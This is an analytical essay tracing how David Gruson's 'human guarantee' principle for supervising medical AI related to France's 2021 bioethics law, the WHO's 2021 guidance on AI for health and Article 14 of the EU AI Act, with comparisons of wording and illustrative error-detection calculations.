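# David Gruson's influence on human oversight in the EU AI Act and on the WHO's guidance on AI for health

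## The human guarantee in France, 2017 to 2021

The human guarantee (*garantie humaine*) is the principle that people should supervise medical AI at critical points in its design and use, and that patients should know when their care involves it. David Gruson, a French former hospital director, has promoted it since 2017 through Ethik-IA, an initiative he founded for the purpose. The idea entered public debate while France was revising its bioethics law, a process that ended in August 2021. Gruson holds that it also spread well beyond France. In an August 2022 article, *Pilotage par les données et l’IA en santé*, he listed among its adopters the World Health Organization (WHO), whose 2021 guidance on AI for health has the similar term "human warranty", and the European Commission, which put a rule on human oversight into Article 14 of its draft AI Act.

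Similarity between texts is not enough to establish Gruson's influence, because he was not the first to want people in control of automated decisions. Allouche (2021) points out in *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, a master's thesis in medical ethics, that France's 1978 data-protection law already bars decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing. Influence counts as documented when a record shows how the idea passed from one text to another, through a seat in the group that drafted the later text, a citation, or wording too distinctive to be a coincidence. Gruson's own statements can lead to such a record but are not sufficient evidence on their own.

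### Gruson and Ethik-IA

Gruson came to AI from hospital management. He had been director general of a university hospital, and in September 2017 he left the Fédération hospitalière de France, the federation of public hospitals. On 25 January 2018, a notice in Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Intelligence artificielle et santé, les propositions d’Ethik A*, presented Ethik-IA as his return to the health sector. The notice is also an early printed record of Ethik-IA's proposal for a "garantie humaine" (human guarantee) for AI, under which patients would learn of any algorithm that played a part in their diagnosis.

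Gruson told Allouche in 2021 that the phrase "human guarantee" came from *S.A.R.R.A.*, his 2018 thriller about an AI that produces vaccines during an epidemic threat. He thought such a machine would not be credible without people supervising it, and acquaintances who read over the book saw that the idea was of legal interest.

Ethik-IA informally brought together people who worked on health algorithms and health professionals interested in digital tools, at first without funding. It took part in the public consultation run by Cédric Villani, the mathematician and member of parliament who was preparing a report on AI for the government. Its next opportunity was the bioethics law, which France reviews periodically after a public debate organised by the CCNE, the national ethics advisory committee for the life sciences and health. The 2018 debate was the first to include AI.

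### Two changes to the law

Gruson presented his proposals to a fact-finding mission of the National Assembly, the lower house of Parliament, on 23 October 2018. According to the record of that hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 38* (2018), he wanted only two changes to the law. The first would extend the doctor's duty of information, so that patients would know beforehand that an algorithm was helping with a medical decision. The second would write the human guarantee into law, making the use of algorithmic medicine conditional on human supervision. Good-practice guidelines under the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the public body that assesses health products and care, would cover the rest.

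Gruson based his case for light regulation on a ranking of ethical risks, with too little innovation first. He gave the example of chronic kidney failure, where French funding favoured dialysis three times a week in large centres, although home dialysis or a transplant often suits patients better. He argued that comparing data on the disease and its treatment across a territory would expose such failures, and that rules delaying the use of data would prolong them. The second risk was that over-regulation would drive people to foreign products. A patient with suspected eye disease might email a retinal image to an American company instead of seeing a specialist, and only those with the means could do so.

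The risks of AI itself came last. A doctor who receives a recommendation with 99% certainty may end up simply approving it, and the patient's consent may erode in the same way. Learning algorithms also discard outlying data, which in medicine represents individual people.

At a second hearing, on 4 September 2019, Gruson said bluntly that blocking innovation would be unethical. The kidney example only partly supports this. By his own account, it involved comparing public health data, with no elaborate AI, so it is a better argument for using data than for lenient rules on diagnostic software. He also compared harms that France could already observe with AI risks that he called mere potentialities, a comparison that would weaken as hospitals used more algorithms.

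On liability, too, Gruson advised deputies to leave national law mostly alone. Existing rules made the user responsible for damage in normal operation and the producer responsible for defects. But he saw a gap in the rule exempting producers from liability for risks that nobody could have known about when a product went on sale. An algorithm that kept learning might change so much that its producer could invoke this exemption, leaving the victim without compensation. He wanted a European no-fault scheme for such cases, rather than a French one.

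### Supervision at critical points

Gruson gave his clearest account of how supervision would work at the 2019 hearing before the special committee on the bioethics bill. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2019), he wanted human supervision only at critical points, because supervising every step would stifle improvements to the algorithms. Professionals would have to identify those points case by case. Ethik-IA and the Imagine institute at the Necker hospital in Paris had drafted a model standard that identified them for genomic data.

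In Gruson's account, the rules for medical devices, including checks on the software, would apply before a product was authorised. After authorisation, the technical checks would be repeated, and the human guarantee would add the judgement of professionals and patients. He compared the algorithm to his car, saying that he did not really know how it worked but could tell when it was not working.

Gruson proposed two methods. The first was a second medical opinion, in which a doctor who receives a treatment proposal from an algorithm would consult a more specialised colleague, by telemedicine if necessary. In *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation* (Gruson, 2019), patients as well as professionals could ask for this opinion.

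The other method was the human guarantee college, a panel of doctors, other care staff and patient representatives serving a hospital or a wider area. Every two or three months it would review 20 or 30 files in which an algorithm had given a diagnosis, and consider what people would have done without it. The college could pick some files because of adverse events or risk factors and others at random. It was meant to check whether the algorithm remained medically effective and whether doctors and patients were handing their decisions over to it.

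Gruson gave no estimate of how many errors a college would find, so the following calculation is the reference's own. The proposed rhythm amounts to between 80 and 180 files a year. Suppose that 2% of the algorithm's outputs are wrong, that the college draws its files at random, and that reviewers catch every error. The chance that *n* files reveal at least one error is then 1 − 0.98^*n*:

| Files reviewed | Chance of finding at least one error |
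|---|---|
| 30 (one large session) | about 45% |
| 80 (lowest yearly total) | about 80% |
| 120 (for example, 30 every three months) | about 91% |
| 180 (highest yearly total) | about 97% |

A college would therefore probably learn within a year that the algorithm makes mistakes. It would be harder to notice that the algorithm had got worse. If the error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, a session of 30 files would turn up no error about 29% of the time, against 55% before. Reviewers will also miss some errors. If they catch only half, the chance of finding at least one error in 120 files at the 2% rate falls from 91% to about 70%. Choosing files by risk would help to find faults, but the sample would no longer give a fair estimate of the overall error rate.

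### The CCNE's opinion 129

The principle gained official standing in September 2018, when the CCNE published opinion 129, its contribution to the revision of the bioethics law. Gruson and Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist and CCNE member, had led the committee's working group on digital health. At the 2019 hearing, Gruson told deputies that a good part of the opinion's section on digital technology and AI came from the group's conclusions, and Kirchner confirmed that the two had worked together on the report.

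The committee's proposals, which Gruson reproduced in full, correspond closely to his. The CCNE wanted the law to contain the "fundamental principle" of a human guarantee for digital technology in health, and it wanted patients to know in advance about any use of AI in their care. It also held that regulation that blocked the spread of digital tools would not be ethical, and it preferred soft law, with a supervisory role for the HAS. Gruson's influence is documented here, since he had a seat in the group and the opinion repeats a distinctive phrase that Ethik-IA had been using publicly since at least January.

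The committee extended Gruson's idea. Its human guarantee covers supervision of every use of digital technology in health, whereas Gruson spoke of critical points, and it adds a right to reach a human being who can pass on all the information about one's own care. In opinion 130, of May 2019, the CCNE applied the guarantee to data analysis, where it meant checking the quality of the data, the fit between the algorithm and the question, and the accuracy of results on an independent data set.

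### Objections to the bill

By the time of the 2019 hearing, Gruson had a commercial interest in the subject. He told the committee that he had joined Jouve, a French company with data centres, in mid-July. By August 2022 he was directing the health programme of Luminess, which digitises hospitals' medical records and helps them plan and ethically regulate their use of AI. Such a business can gain both from rules that leave room for AI and from hospitals' need for help with supervision. The principle predates both posts, and Gruson declared no conflicts of interest in his article of early 2019. His 2022 article listing the principle's adopters, however, also promotes Luminess's hospital programme at some length.

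Gruson thought Article 11 of the bill, which dealt with algorithms in care, was well balanced. Serge Uzan, vice-president of the national council of the doctors' professional body, speaking in a personal capacity, found it too short and rather offhand. Doctors would have to inform patients about an algorithm, but he said the great majority could not explain how one works because they had not been trained to. They would still be responsible for the decision, even if they did not have the information or had not understood it. Uzan said he did not object to responsibility, but that the bill did not give doctors the means to bear it.

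Gruson replied that deputies who wanted more protection could name the human guarantee in the law itself. The government would then encourage tools for supervision and report to Parliament every year on whether human guarantee colleges existed, whether training was developing and whether the ministry was paying for research. Parliament would have learned whether doctors were getting the means Uzan asked for, but the proposal would not have obliged anyone to supply them.

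The same worry came up in the interviews that Allouche held in spring 2021, while the bill was still before Parliament. She spoke to nine people in seven interviews, including doctors and developers of decision-support tools. Seven of the nine had never heard of the human guarantee, and one of the two who had was in frequent contact with Gruson. Once they had discussed it, most thought responsibility for errors was a central issue, and some complained that the principle left the individual doctor's position unclear. One hospital professor argued that a tool that is right in 98% of cases and gravely wrong in 2% should stay in use because of its value to the other patients, but this does not settle who is responsible for the errors.

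Allouche concluded that the principle was necessary but insufficient. Her sample is small and close-knit. Four of the nine participants worked on the same stroke project, and none took part as a patient. Her criticism is somewhat more telling because she was not hostile to Gruson. Her acknowledgements thank him warmly, and her account of the principle's origins draws on a conversation with him.

### What became law

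The bill named the principle for a few months in 2021. On 3 February, the Senate, the upper house, voted for a version of Article 11 that applied "a principle of human guarantee" to medical algorithms. Even this version differed from Gruson's model, because it relied mainly on manufacturers meeting the conditions for putting a product on the market and did not mention colleges reviewing cases in hospitals.

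The Assembly took the sentence out again. Berta (2021), in *Amendement n° 1042*, replaced the article's main paragraphs with wording close to the final law. Philippe Berta, the rapporteur, said one aim was to remove another Senate clause, which barred medical decisions based solely on an algorithm, but he gave no reason for dropping the human guarantee. The deletion may be weak evidence of the Assembly's view of the principle, since the Sénat's *Projet de loi bioéthique* (2021), a summary from June, records that the Assembly had largely restored its own version of the whole bill and accepted no article in the Senate's wording. Article 11 also drew little attention at that reading, with about ten of the 1,844 amendments according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Derrière la PMA se cache l’IA*, which still credited the article with introducing the "garantie humaine".

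Article 11 became Article 17 of the law of 2 August 2021 (Journal officiel, *Loi no 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021 relative à la bioéthique*, 2021). It covers medical devices whose algorithms have learned from large data sets. A health professional who decides to use one must make sure the patient knows about it and, where appropriate, about the resulting interpretation. The professionals concerned must know the device is in use and have access to the patient's data and the results. Designers must make sure users can understand how the algorithm works.

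These last duties partly answer Uzan's objection, but they match Gruson's programme less closely. He had warned Allouche against making explainability a legal norm, partly because a decision can be fully explained and still be unjust, yet in 2022 he counted the designers' duty as an element of human supervision. The passages he quoted don't require anyone to re-examine cases once a device is in use, and they provide for neither the second medical opinion nor the college. The duty to inform patients is much closer to what he had sought, although the final wording drops the requirement in Berta's amendment that patients be informed beforehand.

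Gruson acknowledges that the words "garantie humaine" are absent from the law. He says they appear in two documents that accompanied the bill, the explanatory memorandum and the impact study, though the sentence he quotes from the memorandum has the slightly different wording of the guarantee of a human intervention. He regards the law as putting a general ethical principle into practice. His documented influence was on the law's preparation, through the CCNE's opinion, and it is clearest in the duty to inform patients.

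## The World Health Organization's guidance, 2019 to 2021

The WHO published its guidance on AI for health on 28 June 2021, while the French bioethics law was still before Parliament. The guidance is non-binding advice for governments, developers and health services. Two short passages concern "human warranty", the evaluation of AI by patients and clinicians at points of human supervision. One of them traces the idea to France. The WHO thanked Gruson, among others, for contributing to the guidance.

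### How the WHO produced the guidance

The WHO convened an expert group on the subject in September 2019 and says the guidance took eighteen months of deliberation. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, republished the guidance in 2022 as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, which lists those involved. The expert group had 21 members from universities, research bodies and civil society. None represented a company or had an affiliation in France.

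Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich and Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics chaired the group and guided the drafting. Rohit Malpani, a consultant based in France, was the lead writer. Two WHO officials, Andreas Reis and Sameer Pujari, led the project. Twelve outsiders presented at the group's meetings. Another 27 people reviewed the text, including staff of the European Medicines Agency, Privacy International and the World Medical Association.

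The group agreed by consensus on six principles:

- autonomy: machines do not take over decisions that belong to people
- well-being and safety: AI does no harm and serves the public
- transparency: developers, users and regulators can understand the technology
- responsibility: people answer for how AI performs and for the harm it causes
- equity: AI is widely available and free of bias
- sustainability: AI keeps meeting real health needs, and health systems can maintain it

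In the WHO's guidance, human control of AI falls mainly under the principle of autonomy. Under that principle, people should remain in full control of medical decisions, and a clinician should be able to override an AI system. Human warranty falls under a different principle, responsibility, as a way to achieve it. The guidance would therefore have called for human control even without the passages that resemble Gruson's work.

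### Gruson's role as an observer

Gruson was one of the expert group's eight observers. The WHO listed him under "Jouve, France", the company he had joined in July 2019, and did not mention Ethik-IA. The other observers came from UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the OECD, the US Food and Drug Administration, Amnesty Tech, the University of Quebec at Montreal and the drug company Takeda. Since the group had no members from companies, Gruson's new job may explain why he was only an observer.

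The WHO counted observers among those who "contributed to development of this guidance", but did not explain what they were allowed to do. Gruson may have given the lead writer a paragraph, or he may have said little. The expert group had to agree on the principles, so an observer who proposed wording would presumably have had to persuade the group to accept it. His role shows that he had an opportunity to influence the text, but it is weaker evidence of influence than his joint leadership of the CCNE's working group.

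### Comparing the definitions

According to the guidance, human warranty can ensure responsibility for medical AI. Under this approach, patients and clinicians evaluate the technology during its development and deployment. Regulatory principles apply "upstream and downstream of the algorithm", at points of human supervision that professionals, patients and designers identify together. The aim is to keep an algorithm medically effective, open to questioning and ethically responsible as it learns.

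Gruson used almost the same words in his August 2022 article, which proposed applying the principles of regulation "en amont et en aval de l'algorithme lui-même" (upstream and downstream of the algorithm itself) by establishing points of human supervision. This is the closest known wording in his publications, but it appeared more than a year after the guidance, so the similarity alone does not show who borrowed from whom.

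Two earlier texts help to answer that question. The Assemblée nationale recorded what Gruson told deputies on 4 September 2019, before the expert group had written anything. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021), a draft the organisation submitted for discussion in January 2021, already contains both passages on human warranty.

| | Gruson, September 2019 | WHO draft, January 2021 | WHO guidance, June 2021 | Gruson, August 2022 |
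|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules apply | Upstream and downstream of a product's authorisation | "upstream and downstream of the algorithm" | "upstream and downstream of the algorithm" | "upstream and downstream of the algorithm itself" |
| Form of supervision | "a certain degree of human supervision" | "points of human supervision" | "points of human supervision" | "points of human supervision" |
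| Extent of supervision | Critical points, not every step | "usually focused on critical points" | "critical points of supervision" | Critical points, not every step |
| How to identify the points | Case by case, with tools for the purpose | "dialogue among professionals, patients, and designers" | "discussions among professionals, patients and designers" | "shared dialogue" among the same three groups |
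| Role of regulators | The HAS recommends good practice | None in this passage | Regulators or other authorities validate the work | The HAS and the data-protection authority oversee traceability |

Gruson's central idea, supervision at critical points, thus predates the WHO's text. Part of the stated aim does too, because he told deputies in 2019 that a human guarantee college would help control the risk of an algorithm changing as it learned. The formula about the algorithm itself is harder to date. In 2019 he spoke of what happens upstream and downstream of authorisation, and he wanted professionals and patients to judge the product mainly after authorisation. The WHO involved them during development as well.

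The January draft is closer to Gruson's 2022 article than the final guidance is. It uses "dialogue" where the guidance uses "discussions", and its phrase "usually focused on critical points" partly preserves his view that people should not supervise every step. If Gruson had translated the published guidance back into French, he would have had to restore both features himself. He may have seen the draft as an observer and could have borrowed the formula from it. But he would still have had to add his reason for limiting supervision, which he had already given in 2019 and which appears in neither WHO text.

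More likely, the WHO's writer used something Gruson had written or said, which Gruson later reused. In his 2022 article, Gruson introduces the formula by saying that the debate over digital tracking during the Covid-19 pandemic showed the need to apply the principle immediately. That would have been more topical in 2020, which suggests that he was reusing an older paragraph. Allouche, whose thesis predates the guidance by a week, also attributed to Ethik-IA the idea of supervising an algorithm at two stages, design and real-life use.

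The word "warranty" is further evidence of a French source. A warranty is normally a seller's promise about a product, so an English speaker would be unlikely to use the word for the supervision of algorithms. It makes sense as a literal translation of *garantie*, although Allouche and Gruson both translated the principle as "human oversight". The wording makes a shared French origin more likely than coincidence, but it does not identify the translator.

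### What the WHO changed

In its guidance, the WHO specified where supervision should take place but left out Gruson's warning that supervision at every step would block innovation. Gruson was as worried about too much supervision as too little, and he saw critical points as a way to limit it as well as require it.

"Human warranty" is narrower than *garantie humaine*. The definition also omits the human guarantee college and the second medical opinion, and does not specify who should organise the evaluations, how often they should happen or how many cases people should examine. The guidance separately covers the duty to tell patients about AI, the other half of Gruson's principle, as part of informed consent.

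Other parts of the guidance call for regular tests, under independent oversight, that are broad enough to compare an algorithm's performance by race, ethnicity, gender and age. A college would struggle to detect differences between these groups because its small samples would include too few patients from most of them.

Between January and June 2021, the WHO added the validation by regulators, giving them a stronger role than Gruson had proposed for the HAS. It also made a stronger claim for human warranty, changing the draft's wording that it "enabled" responsibility to say that responsibility "can be assured" by it.

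That claim is doubtful. Supervision can reveal errors without settling who is responsible for them. Some of Allouche's interviewees had already noticed this gap in the French principle. The guidance proposes further measures, including compensation and procedures for separating the responsibility of manufacturers from that of clinicians. It also suggests a "faultless responsibility model", in which everyone who developed or deployed a harmful system is responsible, whatever their intentions or control over the outcome. Gruson had advocated a European no-fault scheme for some of these cases, but the two proposals are only broadly similar and share no distinctive wording.

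### The passage on French law

The guidance mentions human warranty again in a short section on bioethics laws. According to that section, France's revised law, "endorsed in 2019", includes standards for "human supervision, or human warranty". These standards supposedly require patients and clinicians to evaluate AI at critical points in its development and deployment.

This is wrong about both the date and the content. In 2019 there was only a bill, and the law of August 2021 came five weeks after the guidance. The January draft had described the law as "enacted in 2019", so someone at the WHO apparently saw a problem and softened the word. The draft predates the Senate's vote to name the principle in the bill. Its cover page gives 30 November 2020 as the deadline for early comments, and one of its checklists is dated 3 November. The French law also doesn't require the evaluations that the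 WHO described.

The mistake helps trace the idea. The guidance cites Institut Pasteur's *French Bioethics Law* (2019), an article about the public consultation that preceded the bill. The article summarises the CCNE's opinion 129, including a proposal for a secure national platform for health data. The WHO's passage describes the platform in almost the same words, but presents it as part of the law. The passage's writer probably mistook the committee's advice, in this article or a similar summary, for legislation.

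The article does not account for the rest of the passage, because it does not mention a "human warranty", critical points or evaluation by patients and clinicians. The critical points are part of Gruson's version, and are unlikely to have come from the CCNE's definition, because the committee wanted supervision of every use of digital technology. Gruson had also told deputies in 2019 that Article 11 of the bill put the human guarantee into practice, which is close to the WHO's reading of French law. This is the strongest textual evidence of his influence on the guidance.

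### Other possible routes

Neither passage cites Gruson or Ethik-IA. A reference to a Council of Europe page on public debate follows the definition of human warranty, but it supports the advice to consult the public and does not appear to be the source of the definition. Gruson's role is therefore unconfirmed, though the WHO did not credit anyone else with the idea.

Someone else could have brought it to Geneva. Malpani worked from France and may have followed the debate there. The CCNE had sought the views of ethics committees in Europe, North America and Japan by the time it published opinion 129. The Council of Europe had its own observer, Lee Hibbard. It also knew about the French consultation, which it describes in *France*, an entry on the 2018 debate.

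These routes could explain how the WHO learned of a French "human guarantee". They explain less convincingly where the critical points and the dialogue among professionals, patients and designers came from, unless the person who passed on the idea also knew Gruson's version. That person may have known it, since Gruson was already promoting it in print. The abstract of an interview by Gruson and Granger (2020), in *Vers la régulation de l’intelligence artificielle par la garantie humaine*, names him as the originator of the principle. If another participant did pass on the idea, Gruson would still have influenced the guidance, but through his publications and his work in France rather than his role as an observer.

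### Gruson's claims and the ITU's republication

At the hearing on 4 September 2019, Gruson told deputies that the WHO was now taking up the human guarantee and had convened a working group on AI ethics. The WHO dates the expert group's appointment to that same month, 21 months before the guidance was published. His statement shows that he knew about the work from the start, but not that the group had adopted his idea. At that stage he could have had little more to go on than expressions of interest.

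By 2021 the claim had a firmer basis. Citing a webinar of 25 May, Allouche reported that a WHO task force had taken up the principle and would issue a recommendation in July. The January draft supports the first part, and the predicted date was off by only a few days. In 2022 Gruson wrote that the principle was "inserted" in the WHO's recommendations. This describes the text fairly, although human warranty is only one method under one of the six principles. His article did not mention that he had been an observer, which makes the WHO's adoption of the idea look more independent than it was but also leaves out some of the best evidence for his influence.

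The guidance gained a second publisher on 2 June 2022, when the ITU's Focus Group on AI for Health approved it as one of its own documents. In the January draft, the WHO had already asked the group's members, especially programmers, to comment on a checklist for developers, and had invited the group's specialist teams to try out the principles.

The ITU's approval is weak evidence of how outsiders received the guidance. Reis chaired the focus group's working group on ethics, Pujari was vice-chair of the focus group, and both edited the republished version. The ITU also classified the document as informative, with no mandatory provisions. The republished text still described France's bioethics law as "endorsed in 2019", ten months after France had enacted it.

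## The EU AI Act's human oversight rule, 2018 to 2024

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is binding law, unlike the WHO's guidance. Its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, including many AI medical devices. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems, meaning that people must be able to monitor, interpret, override and stop them while they are in use. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital, which uses it professionally.

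Gruson regards Article 14 as a European version of his human guarantee. The two overlap, but the European Commission's papers of 2019 and 2020 trace human oversight to other sources and do not mention Gruson, Ethik-IA, the CCNE or the French bioethics law.

### The GDPR and the expert group

EU law restricted automated decisions before Gruson founded Ethik-IA. Article 22 of the April 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can also ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 protects them less when software only advises a professional, because the decision is then usually not "solely" automated.

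In 2018, the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines for AI. The group first met on 27 June (European Commission, 2018). Its final membership was 50 experts, with 23 from industry, 17 from universities and 10 from civil society and public bodies (European Commission, 2022). The group published a draft in December 2018 and the final guidelines in April 2019.

"Human agency and oversight" was the first of the guidelines' seven requirements. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper welcoming the guidelines, describes three approaches to oversight:

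- human-in-the-loop: people intervene in every decision cycle of the system
- human-on-the-loop: people can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation
- human-in-command: people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social effects, and decide when and how to use it

Some of this resembles Gruson's thinking. The European Commission noted that intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, and Gruson also opposed supervision at every step. Human-on-the-loop covers both design and use, as the human guarantee does. However, the definitions do not include critical points that professionals choose with patients, or a panel that reviews past cases. The Commission said the guidelines built in particular on work by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies.

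The dates make French influence possible. Ethik-IA was promoting the human guarantee by January 2018, and the CCNE endorsed it three months before the expert group published its draft. The group had at least one member based in France, Nozha Boujemaa, who directed a data and AI institute at Université Paris-Saclay, as CHECKpoint eLearning's *University Paris-Saclay to Advise EU on AI Strategy* (2018) reported. The group also met representatives of the member states and received comments from 511 organisations and individuals. Any of them could have raised the human guarantee, but there is no evidence so far that anyone did, and the comments have not been checked.

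The European Commission promised to publish the names of the group's members in its Register of Expert Groups. That list would show whether Gruson belonged, but it has not been checked either.

### The White Paper of February 2020

The Commission based its case for putting oversight into law partly on a trial of the guidelines. In the second half of 2019, more than 350 organisations tested the checklist that accompanied them. According to the Commission's *Livre blanc sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2020), the French edition of its White Paper on AI, the main finding was that existing law already reflected several of the requirements but, in many sectors, did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

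The White Paper proposed human oversight as a possible legal requirement for high-risk AI and gave four examples of how it could work:

- A person reviews the output before it takes effect, as when an authority refuses social security benefits.
- The output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards, as when a bank refuses a credit card.
- People monitor the system and can switch it off, as in a driverless car.
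- Designers build in limits, such as making the car stop in poor visibility.

None of these examples is medical, although the White Paper named healthcare as a sector where AI could be high-risk.

Gruson wrote in 2022 that the White Paper had taken up the principle of the human guarantee. The White Paper does support human supervision, but nothing in it suggests that the Commission got the idea from him. Its French edition uses "contrôle humain" (human control) and never "garantie humaine". The closest wording is "est garantie" (is guaranteed), an ordinary use of the verb in a sentence on the need for a suitable degree of human participation.

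The Commission also cited member states' work on AI, including a German proposal for five levels of risk, a Danish data ethics label and a Maltese certification scheme. It did not mention the French bioethics bill, which the French parliament was then considering. If the Commission had taken the principle from the French debate, this would have been a natural place to acknowledge it. The omission is not conclusive, because the schemes it cited covered more than health.

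### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Gruson's summary shows that the draft already contained most of Article 14, including the division of oversight measures between the system's developer and its user. Under the draft, the people overseeing a system would have had to understand its capacities and limitations "entièrement" (fully). In the final text, they have to "properly understand" the relevant ones. That is more realistic for hospitals, given Uzan's objection in 2019 that most doctors could not explain how an algorithm works.

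The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. They reached an informal agreement in December 2023 and formally approved the text in the spring of 2024, according to European Sources Online. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, Smuha contrasts the binding regulation with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere had mostly produced.

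In August 2022, Gruson described the draft as being finalised under France's presidency of the Council, which had run from January to June that year. The text was not finalised until almost two years later. The presidency gave French officials an opportunity to shape it, since the country that holds the presidency chairs most of the Council's negotiations. But Article 14 did not originate during the French presidency, because the Commission had written its main elements in 2021.

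The final French text of the Act keeps the White Paper's term, "Contrôle humain", as the title of Article 14 (Menaf Sedik and Christakis, 2024, *Texte Définitif du Règlement IA en Français avec Table des Matières Interactive*). The drafters may still have known of the human guarantee, because translators had good reason to keep an established term and drafters can borrow an idea without its name. But Article 14 lacks the kind of clue that the odd phrase "human warranty" provides in the WHO's guidance.

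Gruson often translates "garantie humaine" as "human oversight". This makes the link between the concept and the Act's rule look closer than it is, because the EU's French term for human oversight is not "garantie humaine".

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14, *Human oversight*, has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The second gives the purpose of this oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

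Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market or into service, and can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

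- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer cannot act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article has no such rule for medicine, where Gruson wanted doctors and patients to be able to ask for a second opinion on an algorithm's proposal.

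Most of Article 14 covers how the provider designs and supplies the system. The deployer's main duty, under Article 26(2) of the Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A hospital could not meet this duty by naming a junior employee who had no power to overrule the software.

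Together, the two articles require that someone be able to step in, but they don't specify how many outputs that person must check. The final rule is closest to two of the White Paper's four examples, monitoring the system with the power to stop it and building in limits. Review of every output before it takes effect became a general requirement only for biometric identification.

### An example: eye scans in a hospital

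A hospital might photograph the eyes of its diabetic patients and use software to check for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and decide which patients should see an ophthalmologist. Software that a manufacturer intends for a medical purpose is a medical device under EU law. It is also a high-risk AI system if the medical device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most diagnostic software.

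The provider might design the software to mark the areas of the retina that led to its result and to reject blurred images. The provider would have to explain the software's limitations, such as worse performance with certain cameras. The hospital would assign a trained ophthalmologist to oversee the software. She could overrule a result that looked wrong and, if a new camera caused several strange results, stop using it and have colleagues read the scans themselves.

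How much this protects patients depends on which scans she sees. The following figures are invented for illustration. The hospital screens 5,000 patients a year, of whom 500 need treatment. The software correctly flags 450 of those 500, misses the other 50, and wrongly flags 450 of the 4,500 healthy patients.

If the ophthalmologist examines only the 900 flagged scans, she can correct the false alarms. The 50 patients with missed disease are among the 4,100 whom the software cleared, and she has no reason to look at their scans. She can override these results but probably never will. Article 14 does not expressly forbid this arrangement, although a regulator could argue that oversight is not effective if no one checks the cleared scans.

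A human guarantee college, the panel Gruson proposed for reviewing past cases, could examine cleared scans that she does not check. If it reviewed 120 randomly chosen cleared scans a year, the sample would have about a 77% chance of including at least one missed case. The review would come too late for some patients, but it could prompt the hospital to check more cleared scans.

### Comparison with the human guarantee

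| | Articles 14 and 26(2) | Gruson's human guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The provider designs the measures, and the hospital assigns trained staff | Professionals, patients and designers choose the critical points, and a college reviews cases |
| When? | During use, after preparation by the provider | Before and after the software enters use |
| Does the hospital tell the patient? | Not required | Yes, beforehand |
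| Do patients help review the software? | Not required | Yes, through representatives on the college |
| Does anyone re-examine past cases? | Not required | Yes, 20 or 30 files every two or three months |

Article 14 is stronger than the human guarantee in that it is enforceable, applies well beyond health and lists more precisely what the person in charge must be able to do. But the human guarantee gives patients a larger role and does more to detect errors that nobody noticed at the time.

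Other articles of the Act fill only part of the gap. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. The list includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, but not ordinary diagnostic devices, which are high-risk because of the medical device rules. A patient in the emergency department might therefore have a right to be told about the use of AI, while the eye patient would not.

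The right to an explanation in Article 86 has the same limit. Article 50 requires providers to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, but only for systems that interact with them directly, such as chatbots. The eye software only analyses a photograph. The GDPR could help if nobody looked at the cleared scans, because the decision to send a patient home might then count as solely automated. In France, the bioethics law of 2021 closes much of this gap by requiring the professional who uses such a device to make sure the patient knows about it.

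The Act's monitoring rules come closer to the college. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A provider with data from many hospitals could detect a fall in accuracy that a college would miss in its small samples. But the missed eye cases would enter the data only if someone later discovered them, and these articles don't require anyone to re-examine a sample of cleared scans or to include patients in the review.

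Reviewing cases in colleges may also help professionals adjust their own practice, a benefit that Article 14 largely leaves out. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin while the Act was still under negotiation, Gruson called this one of the colleges' main lessons. He counted about a dozen supervision schemes already in place, in fields such as dental care, radiology and pharmacy, but gave no results from them, so it is hard to judge how much effect they had.

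### Gruson's claims about the Act

Gruson's claim that Article 14 introduces the human guarantee is only partly right. In his 2022 article, he said the draft Act contained the two main elements of the French law and of Ethik-IA's methods: informing the users of an AI system and supervising the system in design and use. The supervision element is a fair match. The information element matches only because he changed who is informed. His account of the French law has the patient being informed, while Article 14 is concerned with the professionals who use the system.

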